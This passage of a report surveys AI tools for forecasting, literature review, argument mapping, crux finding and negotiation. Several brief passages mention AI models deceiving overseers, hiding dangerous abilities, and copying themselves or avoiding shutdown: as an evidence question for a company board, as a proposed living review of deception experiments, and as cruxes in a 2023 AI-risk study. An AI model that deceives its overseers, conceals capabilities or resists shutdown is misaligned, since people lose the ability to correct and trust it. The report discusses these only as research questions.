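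Conditional forecasts are most useful when the condition is something the decision-maker controls. Suppose an AI company is considering a safeguard that costs $30 million. Forecasters put the chance of a serious incident at 6% without it and 4% with it, and an incident would do $5 billion of damage. The safeguard is worth buying because lowering the chance by 2 percentage points prevents $100 million in expected damage. The company could not have worked this out from the 6% forecast alone. Rosenberg says that such forecasts, including how much various safeguards would reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks, are often the most helpful to decision-makers, and that prediction markets have no good way to collect them. But AI systems have done worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

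A decision-maker also needs to know the reasons behind a forecast. Coefficient Giving's staff wrote that a record of accuracy often fails to convince on its own. If the company knows the reasons for the 6%, it may recognize a false assumption from private experience, such as that its staff will review every alert. AI could help because users could give it confidential documents to work from, which Rosenberg has heard is especially important to decision-makers. But an AI's explanation may not be what produced its number. Coefficient Giving's call suggests testing this by changing the factor that the AI cites and seeing whether its answer changes too.

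Some of the most influential forecasts have been stories. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress, reached a wide audience, and one commenter believed that the American vice-president had read it. Eli Lifland, who works on such scenarios, wrote in the LessWrong comments on *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that he is much more excited about them than about crowd probabilities, because they give people new ways of thinking about a problem. Marcus expects the scenario to prove wrong and make people who worry about AI look silly. A vivid story may well change more decisions than a calibrated number, so it would also do more harm if it were wrong.

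An AI forecast can be ready the same day, but that helps little if a ministry takes six months to buy the software or if officials are unsure what to ask. The Swift Centre's director reports that people who built AI forecasting tools, some of them in government, kept finding that users wanted help identifying the right questions more than they wanted probabilities.

### Will people act more readily on AI forecasts?

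Finnveden expects better forecasts to change decisions. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, he guesses that human forecasting never caught on because its methods, though useful, did not let outsiders beat experienced professionals, and professions are slow to change their habits. He thinks AI forecasting will catch on more easily because people already measure AI's performance in numbers, so getting probabilities from it and scoring them won't meet the same resistance. He also expects strong incentives to use AI as it pulls ahead of human experts. This is his best guess, and he admits that he doesn't know much about why human forecasting failed to spread. Coefficient Giving's call credits him with "substantial input".

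The argument explains why AI will produce probabilities better than it explains why anyone will use them. The people who build and test AI are in the habit of scoring it, but the officials in the Treasury account are not among them. Making forecasts easier to produce does not make them easier for a minister to read, or more welcome to a manager who would have to admit a mistake. Finnveden himself expected friction with governments and suggested that developers improve their tools elsewhere first.

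His argument works better for AI companies, whose leaders, Rosenberg says, tend to be comfortable with numbers and open to forecasts. It may also work if forecasts are built into tools that people already use. An official who asks a chatbot to draft a policy memo may get advice shaped by a forecast without asking for one. Vivalt thinks AI systems may be more likely than people to use forecasts in their own work. That would bypass the private office, but it would also hide the forecast from anyone who might want to challenge it.

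If most of the benefit comes from colleagues discovering that they disagree, an AI tool that gives them a forecast of 45% in ten minutes could even reduce that benefit. A tool could avoid this by collecting each person's estimate first, then showing how much the estimates differ, along with the AI's own forecast.

Vivalt knew of no randomised trial of whether forecasts affect decisions, and she was planning one in economics. A grantmaker could run a trial of AI forecasts by giving them to a random half of its teams, asking every team to record its decision before and after the forecasts are handed out, and comparing how often the two groups changed their decisions. It would take longer to learn whether the changes were improvements, because the grants would have to succeed or fail first.

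## Do research synthesis tools need outside help?

A research synthesis tool can draft in minutes a review that would take a team of researchers 6 to 18 months. Take the parent who wants to know whether honey eases a child's cough. A *systematic review*, the most thorough kind of synthesis, would answer the question in six stages:

1. *Search.* The reviewers look through several databases for every study that might be relevant, which can produce thousands of records.
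2. *Screening.* They throw out studies that break rules they set in advance, such as trials on adults.
3. *Data extraction.* They copy the results out of each remaining study. A trial may report coughing after one night and again after a week, so they have to take the figure that their question calls for.
4. *Appraisal.* They judge how far to trust each study. Parents who know that their child got honey may report less coughing.
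5. *Combination.* They calculate an average effect, a step known as meta-analysis.
6. *Writing.* They report the result and how certain they are of it.

The average weights each trial by its precision, usually 1/SE², where SE is the standard error, a measure of how much the result could vary by chance. Suppose a small trial finds that honey lowers a cough score by 1.0 point (SE 0.5) and a larger one finds 0.4 points (SE 0.25). The weights are 4 and 16, so the combined effect is (4 × 1.0 + 16 × 0.4)/20 = 0.52 points (SE 0.22), which is statistically significant. But suppose the search missed another large trial (SE 0.25) that found no effect. Including it would lower the combined effect to 0.29 points (SE 0.17), which is not significant, so the missed trial could change what the parent is told.

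Software now exists for every stage. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MetaRigor*, compared eleven systems and found that only two, including their own, fully cover the process from search to writing. The developers of the other have published no formal test of how well it works. The MetaRigor system was tested from start to finish on seven reviews and scored 77% on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong results. In the systems the team traced, early mistakes carried through to the end. For example, if a program extracts the one-week figure by mistake, it then appraises and combines the wrong result.

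### How well do they review trials?

The best published results come from otto-SR, which automates screening, data extraction and part of the appraisal. Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, compared it with graduate-level researchers on 32,357 records and 4,495 pieces of data from published reviews:

| Task | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|
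| Eligible studies kept | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Ineligible studies rejected | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Data extracted correctly | 93.1% | 79.7% |

The team then used otto-SR to redo and update twelve reviews from Cochrane, an organisation whose reviews guide medical practice. It found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the extra studies may have been published too late for those reviews to include. After two people checked the output, two of the reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it.

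The developers ran these tests themselves, and otto-SR did not automate searching. Outsiders can't easily check the results because, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the tool was still unreleased in 2026.

An independent test found the largest failures in searching. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, gave the questions from four published reviews to Elicit, a commercial research assistant. Elicit screened the 500 papers it ranked as most relevant to each question. On average it ended up with 39.5% of the eligible studies, while the original searches had found 94.5%. Of the 91 studies it failed to find, 76 were in the database it searches, so the problem was mainly in choosing the 500. Elicit also found eleven eligible studies that the reviewers had missed, which makes it useful as an extra search.

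That test dates from early 2025. By July 2026, a single Elicit report could rank 5,000 records. *Patient-centered access to mental health care at selected life-course stages*, a review that combined Elicit with ordinary searches, used a report that ranked that many. Ranking ten times as many papers may have fixed part of the problem.

A good review takes more than a good search. *MetaSyn* (Xie, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested several research systems on 86 published reviews. The best search found 91.7% of the eligible articles, but no system's final report listed more than 51.2% of them. Given only the eligible articles, GPT-5.4 still listed just 48%. These systems were simple and worked largely from abstracts, so a more heavily engineered product might do much better. The gap between them and otto-SR suggests that how developers divide up and check the work matters a great deal.

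### Evidence that does not come in trials

The trials of honey can be averaged because they all measure roughly the same thing. Suppose a company's board wants to know how likely its new AI model is to deceive the people overseeing it. The evidence might include experiments that tempt models to lie, the company's own safety report, a few incidents, and theoretical arguments. If one model lied in 10% of runs in one experiment and another lied in 40% of runs in a different experiment, the average of 25% would mean nothing. *Ontology-constrained multi-LLM scoring of hypothesis support in the predictive processing literature* describes the same difficulty in neuroscience, where studies with different methods may have no common scale. The usual alternative to averaging is a written review, which is harder for others to reproduce.

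Such a question also has no accepted answer yet, so researchers can't score a report on the new model the way they score otto-SR, against the decisions of earlier reviewers. Strong results on medical trials are therefore weak evidence that a tool would help the board.

The board would probably turn to a "deep research" product, an AI that searches the web for several minutes and writes a long report with links. These products miss a lot of work that experts consider important. In *TaxoBench* (2026), the best of seven products found 21% of the papers that experts cited in their surveys, and the best of three newer ones found 25%. An expert's reading list is not the only good one, but a board would want to know about most of the papers these products missed.

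Research synthesis tools can also leave out a whole side of an argument. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) put debate questions to commercial products and counted an answer as one-sided unless it contained points both for and against. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided answers to 54.7% of the questions, and Microsoft Copilot's equivalent mode did so for 94.8%. People who disagree about AI risk could each get a report that supports the view implied by their question.

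Experts nevertheless preferred answers from OpenScholar, an open-source AI literature-review system from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington, to answers written by other experts about 50% to 70% of the time, according to Nature Asia (2026). Length may partly explain this preference. OpenScholar's answers averaged 706 or 1,447 words, depending on the version, while the human ones averaged 424, according to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*.

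Other comparisons have produced conflicting results. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), experts preferred the developers' own system to human-written surveys 83% of the time, but the writing-quality comparison rested on only 24 judgements. In *LitReview Arena* (2026), experts rated GPT-5.2 the best of the AI systems but below human drafts. It was weakest at organising the material and suggesting further research, the two qualities that best predicted which drafts experts found useful. A review of the evidence on deception would need both, since the writer has to explain how experiments, incidents and arguments fit together.

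### Do the sources support the claims?

A deep research report looks trustworthy because nearly every claim has a link. The crudest error is a link to a page that never existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found this error in 3% to 13% of the links from ten systems, mostly 2025 models or older. They also wrote a free 83-line program that looks up each link on the web and in an archive of old pages. When three models used it to correct their own answers, fewer than 1% of their links were still broken.

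A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports using the same research software, then had another model compare each claim with its source. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page, but the sources supported only 39% to 77% of the claims.

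More searching lowered the share of claims that had support. When GPT-5.4 used its search tools twice, 79% of the claims in its reports had support, but when it used them 150 times, only 17% did. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. A user who pays for a longer search may therefore get a less reliable report.

These figures probably overstate the problem. The researchers' software treated a link at the end of a passage as the source for every earlier sentence without a link, including sentences the model may not have meant to attribute to it. The judge was a language model, and people had checked only 50 to 100 of its verdicts. But Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested commercial products by a different method and found that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate. Both tests are imperfect, but they agree closely enough to be decent evidence that many citations are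 inaccurate.

### A crowded field

Research synthesis has attracted more developers than most AI applications. *CompareDR* (2026) tested deep research systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, five Chinese companies and an open-source project. Perplexity, You.com and Microsoft have their own. Elicit started in a non-profit laboratory and is now a company with venture capital and two paid tiers. The start-up Consensus and large publishers such as Elsevier also sell AI tools for searching research papers.

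OpenScholar, a free public option, searches 45 million open-access papers, and anyone can download the model and its data, according to Ai2's *Now in Nature* (2026). Ai2 has since built its report-writing tool, Asta, on this work and is extending the approach to longer reports with another system, DR Tulu.

New entrants can also catch up quickly. In *QUEST* (2026), four people ranked reports on 100 tasks without knowing which system had written them. OpenAI's product had an average rank of 1.83, Google's 2.09, and the new QUEST system 2.29. If a newcomer can get this close, a grant for another general research assistant would probably make better reports available only slightly sooner.

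### What the market leaves undone

The most obvious gap is checking that sources support claims. Google's 2025 deep research agent averaged 113 links per question, according to Rao and colleagues. At three minutes a link, a user would need more than five and a half hours to check them all. A tool could do this automatically and show the source sentence that supports each claim, or warn that there isn't one. (Judging whether a politician's claim is true belongs with fact-checking.) Anthropic already sells part of this, a feature for developers that ties statements to exact passages in the documents they supply.

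AI safety could also use *living reviews*, which researchers update whenever important new evidence appears. An ordinary review of whether models deceive their overseers could be out of date within months, because companies would already have replaced the models tested. The International AI Safety Report gathers evidence on AI risks at intervals, but a living review of one question could go deeper and change more often. For each experiment, the review could record which model the researchers tested, how hard they pushed it to lie, whether anyone had replicated the result, and whether the model's developer ran the test.

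The software could not yet keep such a review up to date by itself. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* found that even in medicine, language models can write search queries but can't reliably run the search or screening alone. An AI could propose additions each week, and a person could decide which to accept.

Whoever ran the review would also have to assess work that no journal has reviewed, since much AI safety research first appears as preprints, company reports and blog posts. AI could help with these assessments. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists judged GPT-5.2's reviews as good as or better than those of the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of 82 papers from Nature-family journals. But the AI reviewers could consult each paper's full source and code, and a company's report on its own model may come without code or data.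 Medicine has a standard checklist for judging randomised trials, but a reviewer of deception experiments would need a different one, with questions such as whether the model could detect that it was being tested.

### Will the gaps close by themselves?

In its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving expected AI companies to reduce invented facts and sources by default, because customers object to glaring errors. It also expected many subtler errors and biases to remain, because they "won't hurt AI models' commercial viability".

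There is good evidence for the first prediction. If 83 lines of free code can remove nearly all the dead links, funders won't need to worry about them for long. Some firms also have reason to care about less obvious errors. The consultancy PwC employs the researchers behind *Cited but Not Verified*, and most of the *DeepTRACE* team worked at the software company Salesforce. A consultancy or law firm can lose clients by giving them false information, so it should be willing to pay for a better checker.

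But newer models did not consistently support their claims better in the test by Onweller and colleagues:

| Model | Claims supported, older version | Claims supported, newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (4.5, then 4.6) | 77% | 54% |
| GPT (5.2, then 5.4) | 59% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet (4.5, then 4.6) | 52% | 59% |

Three pairs of models in one test cannot establish a trend, but they show that a new release can be worse in this respect. Customers might not notice, because a dead link is obvious when clicked but finding an unsupported claim means reading the source. The people who ranked reports for *QUEST* considered readability, insight, completeness and whether the report followed instructions, and a report could do well on all four with poor citations. Non-experts may not spot other weaknesses either. *Deep Research Agents* recounts that Ong and colleagues used OpenAI's product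 to draft a review of research on signs of disease in the eye, and non-expert readers could hardly tell the draft from a human-written review.

Crude errors will probably disappear without outside help, while unsupported claims will last longer, especially in products for people who rarely check. A funder could get these claims fixed sooner by paying for a public ranking of the products people use. Human readers would check a sample of each product's claims, with a new test after every major release. Coefficient Giving thought that public evaluations might start a "race to the top" among developers. A ranking would cost much less than building a rival product, and companies could use the results to improve their own.

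Even with better products, someone would still have to maintain a living review of deception research and publish it for people who won't pay. A drug company will buy a review of its own market, but the board, rival companies and a regulator would all benefit from the same review of deception research, so each could wait for another to fund it. Such a review would also speed up AI progress less than a better general research assistant would.

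## Can AI find what a disagreement turns on?

Two people can read the same review of the evidence and still disagree about what to do. An *argument map* is a diagram of such a dispute. It puts the main claim at the top and the reasons and objections below it, with lines to show which statement supports or attacks which. Here is a small one for the two sisters who quarrel over their late mother's house:

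- *Claim:* We should sell the house.
  - *Reason:* The roof needs replacing, and we can't afford a new one.
  - *Reason:* Neither of us wants to live there.
  - *Objection:* House prices in the town are rising, so we should wait.
  - *Objection:* We could let the house and pay for the roof out of the rent.

The two halves of the roof argument only work together, since a bad roof is no reason to sell if the sisters can pay for a new one. Someone who raises the objection about rent accepts both halves but denies that the sisters therefore have to sell. Specialists call this an *undercut*. Someone making a *rebuttal* would deny one of the facts, for example by producing a letter from a surveyor who found the roof sound.

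Language models struggle to draw a whole map in one go, partly because they lose track of long texts and partly because the same text can reasonably be mapped in several ways. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, split the job into small steps. Their system picks out the statements that belong to the argument and rewrites them so that each makes sense alone. It identifies the main conclusion and looks for the statements that directly support or attack it, then repeats this for each of those statements, working down the map. Later steps place any leftover statements, mark undercuts, and add premises that the writer took for granted. For the sisters, one such premise might be that no bank will lend them the money.

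On 42 short arguments from a textbook, most of them a few sentences long, the system found the main conclusion 92.5% of the time and got about 81% of the links right. It did much worse on two standard test collections. These are its scores for finding links, where 100 is perfect:

| Texts | The system alone | The system, given the right passages | A specialised system from 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
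| Abstracts of medical trials | 21 | 52 | 40 |
| Student essays | 0.4 | 23 | 56 |

The system's low scores when working alone are partly due to the tests, which count a passage as found only if it exactly matches the one a human annotator marked. A mismatch also makes any links to that passage count as wrong. But even when given the right passages, the system did poorly on the essays, which are much longer than the abstracts. Its maps also varied considerably from one run to the next. Developers could probably do better by training a model for the task, since *From Argument Components to Graphs* (2026) reports that specially trained language models now score highest on the standard tests.

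These tests compare a map with an expert's map, but don't measure whether anyone reasons better with one. Diagrams are common in textbooks on argument, so teachers evidently think they help. But a student who draws a map is practising reasoning, while a minister who gets one from software only has to read it, so the benefit may not carry over. A funder could test whether reading a map helps by giving some officials a long policy paper and others the same paper with a map, then asking everyone which assumption the recommendation depends on most.

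### How to measure a crux

A map of a serious dispute might contain fifty statements, but it doesn't show which are cruxes. One way to identify them is to calculate, for each statement, how much the disagreement would shrink on average if both people learned whether it was true.

Suppose Anna puts the risk of a certain kind of AI disaster at 20% and Ben puts it at 2%. Let X be the claim that, before 2030, inspectors will catch an AI model hiding a dangerous ability.

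| | Chance of X | Risk if X is true | Risk if X is false | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 50% | 32% | 8% | 20% |
| Ben | 10% | 11% | 1% | 2% |
| Gap between them | | 21 points | 7 points | 18 points |

Each person's present estimate is an average of the two possible ones, weighted by the chance of X. For Anna that is 0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 8 = 20. To find the expected gap they also need a single probability for X, and they disagree about that too. If they split the difference at 0.3, the expected gap is 0.3 × 21 + 0.7 × 7 = 11.2 points. Learning the answer would therefore cut the gap by 6.8 points on average, or 38%. (By Anna's probability the expected gap would be 14 points, and by Ben's it would be 8.4.)

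If X turned out to be true, though, Anna's estimate would rise by 12 points and Ben's by only 9, so the gap between them would grow from 18 points to 21. A good crux can therefore leave two people further apart in points. They would be closer as a ratio, because Anna's estimate is now ten times Ben's and would then be only about three times his.

### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute used a measure of this kind in spring 2023, in a project that relied on people to find the cruxes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the project an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The project followed the institute's 2022 tournament, in which AI experts and superforecasters failed to persuade each other about the risk of human extinction.

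The project had 22 participants. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were experts concerned about AI risk, recommended by the project's funder, Coefficient Giving, and others in the effective altruism movement. For eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

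They also proposed possible cruxes, mostly questions that would have an answer by 2030. The researchers were looking for the questions whose answers would most change each group's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

The sceptics' median estimate of that chance rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The discussions caused little of even this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they had done so because policymakers and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4.

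The best crux for bringing the groups together was whether METR or a similar organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to about 21.5 on average, or by about 5%, compared with 38% for Anna and Ben.

One reason is that the two groups were unsure about different things. The concerned participants would learn most from progress in making AI systems reliably do what people intend. The sceptics wanted evidence of lethal technologies or real cases of AI systems seeking power, and put little trust in long theoretical arguments. Popular topics, such as the near-term effects of AI on the economy, were weak cruxes for both groups. Whether its own peers would change their minds was a much better crux for each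 group, but knowing that, though useful, doesn't tell anyone what to investigate.

Much of the disagreement seems to have been about speed. When the researchers asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The groups nearly agreed on the broader question of whether AI would lead to some very bad outcome within the next thousand years, which the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Nothing anyone could learn by 2030 would settle whether the world usually changes slowly.

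Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so a better argument map would probably not have brought them much closer. However, the study was small, and the researchers chose people who disagreed strongly. Two board members who put a risk at 5% and 15% may be easier to reconcile. An AI could also propose and compare thousands of questions, more than the participants could consider.

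It is also unclear how much the gap mattered for policy. One sceptic wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, because both are far too high. Anyone who agrees could skip the argument about probabilities and look for cruxes about what governments should do.

### What AI crux finders can do so far

*Hackathon categories*, a list of project ideas for people building AI reasoning tools, includes a design for a "Crux Finder". A language model interviews two opponents separately, writes an account of where they differ, and guesses at the underlying causes. It then asks each of them to correct the account and repeats the process until the account stops changing. The list contains no test of the idea, but some recent research supports interviewing opponents separately.

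*Illusion of Alignment* (Liu, Luo et al., 2026) describes a tool for meetings that end in apparent agreement. In its example, a manager tells an engineer to "learn Torch" before fixing some code. The engineer agrees and spends a week learning the modern version, but the manager meant an old one. The tool reads the meeting transcript and writes a few multiple-choice questions, which each person answers alone. If two people answer differently, they may have a disagreement that neither had noticed.

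The researchers tried the new tool on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants. It found an average of 2.89 disagreements per meeting that the participants confirmed were real and had not come up in the discussion. GPT-5.4, working the same way, found 1.89. When participants compared questions from three models without knowing which was which, 27 of the 43 preferred the new tool's. But the participants were colleagues who wanted to understand one another, and the researchers didn't track whether their projects went any better.

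Another of the team's experiments shows what limits such tools. On invented conversations with known hidden disagreements, GPT-5.4 scored 49.5 out of 100 when it had only the transcript and the speakers' public roles. When it also had their private goals and assumptions, it scored 82, and a much smaller model reached 76. A crux finder may therefore gain more from a good interview than from a better model. (It would also gain knowledge that could help someone manipulate the people it interviewed, a danger that belongs with the discussion of misuse.)

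AI has already helped with one open dispute between scientists. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, Mellers, Yuan and colleagues worked with two camps of psychologists who studied how people overestimate the share of minority faces in a picture. The camps disagreed about whether the error grows when the same group is also a minority where the viewer lives. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified the central disagreements and drafted experiments, which the scientists refined and ran. The error did grow in those cases, and after seeing the results, the two camps became closer in their confidence about the main claims.

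This is encouraging, but the researchers did not compare their method with a collaboration that had no AI, so the result may be due mostly to the experiments. The psychologists could also settle their crux with two experiments, whereas the participants in the AI-risk project could not run an experiment to find out what happens by 2100.

### Can a model name the crux by itself?

Asking a model what the answer to a question depends on would be cheaper than doing the interviews. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to score the model's response. The researchers gave eight models the same recent news articles about each of 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. For each question, every model had to propose one crux that would be answered within a set 30-day period. The researchers then measured how far the market price for the original question moved between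 the day before the crux's answer came out and the day after.

In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026), the strongest model scored 0.016 bits, a measure of how much the market price moved, while moments picked at random scored 0.007. If every price had started at 50%, those scores would correspond to moves to about 57% and 55%. Price movement is an imperfect measure because traders may anticipate an answer and move the price early. Still, the best models of early 2026 were only slightly better than chance at identifying cruxes. Scores rose closely with general ability, so newer models may already do better.

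A model could get a perfect score on this test without being good at resolving disputes, because the test rewards facts that change the market's opinion. A fact can change two people's opinions without bringing them closer to agreement, as X might for Anna and Ben.

Reber and colleagues tested whether models can predict the cruxes of their own forecasts, meaning the questions that will divide them. A small model, GPT-5.4-nano, read scouting reports on 59 college basketball games and listed the cruxes it expected. It then made nine forecasts of each game, and the researchers compared these in pairs to see what had divided them. Only 13% of the topics appeared on both lists, compared with the 39% expected if both had been drawn at random from the same pool. The lists therefore covered different things, but this doesn't show that random guessing would have found more of the real cruxes. Forecasts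 of 15 news events gave a similar result, although there the full-size GPT-5.4 predicted the cruxes and a smaller model made the forecasts.

Someone who asks a chatbot for the crux of a decision may therefore get a plausible answer that has little to do with the chatbot's advice. Collecting many separate answers and comparing them is safer. Reber and colleagues have published free software that does this, but they note that nobody has tested whether the cruxes it finds help people forecast better.

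### What to fund, and how to score it

The tests so far score a crux finder against a market price or the participants' own verdicts. (AI debate as a way to check hard claims belongs under verifiability.) A market price is no help on AI risk in 2100, because no busy market covers it and the answer will come too late. But people's predictions about how they would change their minds can be checked. Anna, for example, says she would move to 32% if inspectors caught a model hiding an ability. If they do catch one, someone can ask her again. Participants in the 2023 project made forecasts of this kind, many about questions that will have answers by 2030. The institute could therefore find out how many people change their minds as they said they would. If few do, calculations like the one for Anna and Ben aren't very useful.

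The field looks neglected, at least for disputes about AI. Coefficient Giving helped fund the 2023 project, CruxBench and the work by Reber and colleagues, but it has since wound down its Forecasting Fund. Companies that sell meeting software have good reason to build something like the tool for hidden disagreements, because misunderstandings between colleagues cost their customers money. It is less clear who would pay for a tool that helps an AI company and its critics understand each other.

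A trial with real opponents would be more useful to fund than a new model, since general models are getting better at this anyway. It could recruit pairs of people who disagree about a particular decision, such as whether a company should delay a release. Half of the pairs would use a crux finder, and the others would spend the same time discussing the decision with an ordinary chatbot's help. Afterwards, researchers could ask whether each person can state the other's view to the other's satisfaction, whether the pair has agreed on a fact to look up or a test to run, and how far apart they still are on the decision. The tool from the meeting study is free to download, so most of the cost would be people's time.

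### When the facts are not the problem

The sister who wants to keep the house may not care what the roof costs, perhaps because she grew up there and can't bear the thought of strangers living there. Similarly, two officials could agree that a new AI model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a good chance of speeding up medical research, and still disagree about whether to allow it. The calculation for Anna and Ben would find nothing here, because the officials' probabilities are the same. A crux finder could still save them time by showing them this, so that they stop commissioning studies and look for terms they can both accept.

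People also hide their reasons. *Hackathon categories* warns that people in public disputes sometimes defend a claim because they benefit if others believe it. An AI company might argue that a pause would only help its rivals, when its main worry is lost revenue. If someone then shows that the rivals would pause too, the company can find another argument. A tool that accepted its first argument as its real reason will have found a false crux.

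A crux finder can't verify what each side really thinks, but it can ask them to write down, before anyone knows whether a claim is true, what they will do if it is. A company that names its rivals' behaviour as the crux should be able to say what evidence about them would lead it to pause. Its critics learn something about its motives if it refuses, and can begin to put together an offer if it answers.

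## Can AI help organisations and states negotiate?

Both sides lose something by fighting, whoever wins, so there is usually a settlement beforehand that both would prefer. Yet people go to court, unions strike, and states go to war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why even rational leaders fight wars whose losses they would bear themselves.

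Suppose a challenger and a defender dispute a prize worth 1. Each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever wins, and both know that the challenger would win with probability 0.6. The challenger can expect 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from fighting, so it should accept any larger share. The defender can expect 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it should be willing to give up to 0.7 to the challenger. Any settlement that gives the challenger between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better for both sides than fighting.

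One reason they might miss this deal is *private information*. If the challenger believes its chance of winning is 0.8 and the defender thinks it is 0.5, the challenger demands at least 0.7, the defender offers at most 0.6, and no deal exists. A deal exists only if the challenger's estimate exceeds the defender's by no more than the combined costs of conflict. Here the gap is 0.3 and the costs are 0.2. A forecast that both sides trusted could narrow the gap. They can't narrow it just by telling each other the truth, because a weak challenger would also claim to be strong to get a better offer.

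Fearon's other main reason is a *commitment problem*, in which a deal exists but one side would later gain by breaking it. Suppose most of the prize's value lies in the future, and the challenger's chance of winning will rise from 0.6 today to 0.9 next year. The defender would then expect nothing from a fight (0.1 − 0.1), so the challenger could demand the whole prize. If nobody can enforce a promise to take only 0.6, the defender may prefer to fight now for an expected 0.3 (0.4 − 0.1).

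Fearon finds a third reason, *indivisible stakes*, less convincing. Only one prince can sit on a throne, but he can usually compensate his rival with land or money, or they can draw lots. (The loser still has to accept the draw, which is a commitment problem again.)

### A limit on every mediator

In 1983 the economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that no mediator can design rules that guarantee every worthwhile sale, unless someone forces people to take part or an outsider puts in money. Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own valuation of the item, when it isn't certain in advance which of them values it more.

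Suppose a buyer and a seller each value a second-hand bicycle at anything from £0 to £400, with every value equally likely. The best possible rules then allow a sale only if the buyer values the bicycle at least £100 more than the seller does. If the buyer values it at £250 and the seller at £180, they make no deal, though both would have gained from one. These rules lose about 44% of the worthwhile sales but only 16% of the total gains, because the lost sales are the least valuable.

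The theorem applies to any mediator, human or AI, that knows only what the parties tell it. An AI could still come closer to the theorem's limit than people do, and it could sometimes check the facts itself.

### What AI could contribute

Forethought imagines AI systems that represent each side and find complicated bargains in minutes, with the help of a neutral mediator. That would combine several functions, which address different causes of failure:

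| What the AI does | Which cause it addresses |
|---|---|
| Searches for packages of terms | Indivisible stakes, because one issue can compensate for another |
| Carries on many talks at once | None of Fearon's, but it saves time |
| Drafts and compares texts | Commitment, slightly, because clear terms make breaches easier to recognise |
| Mediates in confidence | Private information |
| Checks whether each side keeps its word | Commitment |

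Ten issues with four options each allow more than a million possible packages, too many for any human team to examine. A dozen parties also form 66 pairs, each of which might have something to trade. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest that AI could explore a large range of agreements and work out what different coalitions would think of them. But Fearon assumes rational leaders, who would already have found the best package, so searching and drafting mostly help with causes of conflict he set aside, such as anger and lack of time. These may be what stops a landlord and a tenant from agreeing, but they are less likely to be the main obstacle between two nuclear powers.

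Confidential mediation is a more direct answer to Fearon. For example, an inventor may have to describe an idea before an investor will pay for it, but the investor could then use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) proposes that each send an AI agent to negotiate inside a *trusted execution environment*, a sealed part of a computer that is meant to hide its contents even from the machine's owner. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) explains that if the agents agree, the program releases the agreement, which binds both people. If they don't, it deletes everything they told each other. The inventor therefore loses nothing by telling the agent to disclose the whole idea.

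This result is theoretical and assumes the seal holds. Researchers at Google are interested in similar designs. Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*, argue that a capable model could act as a trusted third party where cryptography alone isn't enough, provided it keeps no memory and strict rules govern its inputs and outputs. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) proposes a version that would also give several parties tamper-resistant evidence of what the model did. Current security probably isn't good enough to protect secrets that a rival government would work hard to steal.

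If the mediator could not leak information, the parties would not have to fear disclosure, but a weak challenger could still claim that its chance of winning is 0.8. The mediator would need to check that claim against evidence, such as maintenance records for the challenger's tanks. Some private information leaves no such records, including how much suffering a government would tolerate before giving in.

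### Experiments between AI agents

Researchers at MIT led a competition in which AI agents held more than 180,000 negotiations, according to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026). People from over 40 countries wrote the agents' instructions, and the agents then met in a round-robin tournament. Their tasks ranged from a simple sale to a contract with several issues.

Friendly, empathetic agents did better on average. Other agents often walked away from one that was instructed to win by ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Dominant agents got more for themselves when they reached a deal, but they and their counterparts created less value together, according to *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), the first version of the competition's paper. Before each of its nearly 400 negotiations, the overall winner, NegoMate, set out its aims, weighed each issue and decided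 when it would walk away. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for value created, value claimed and its counterparts' satisfaction.

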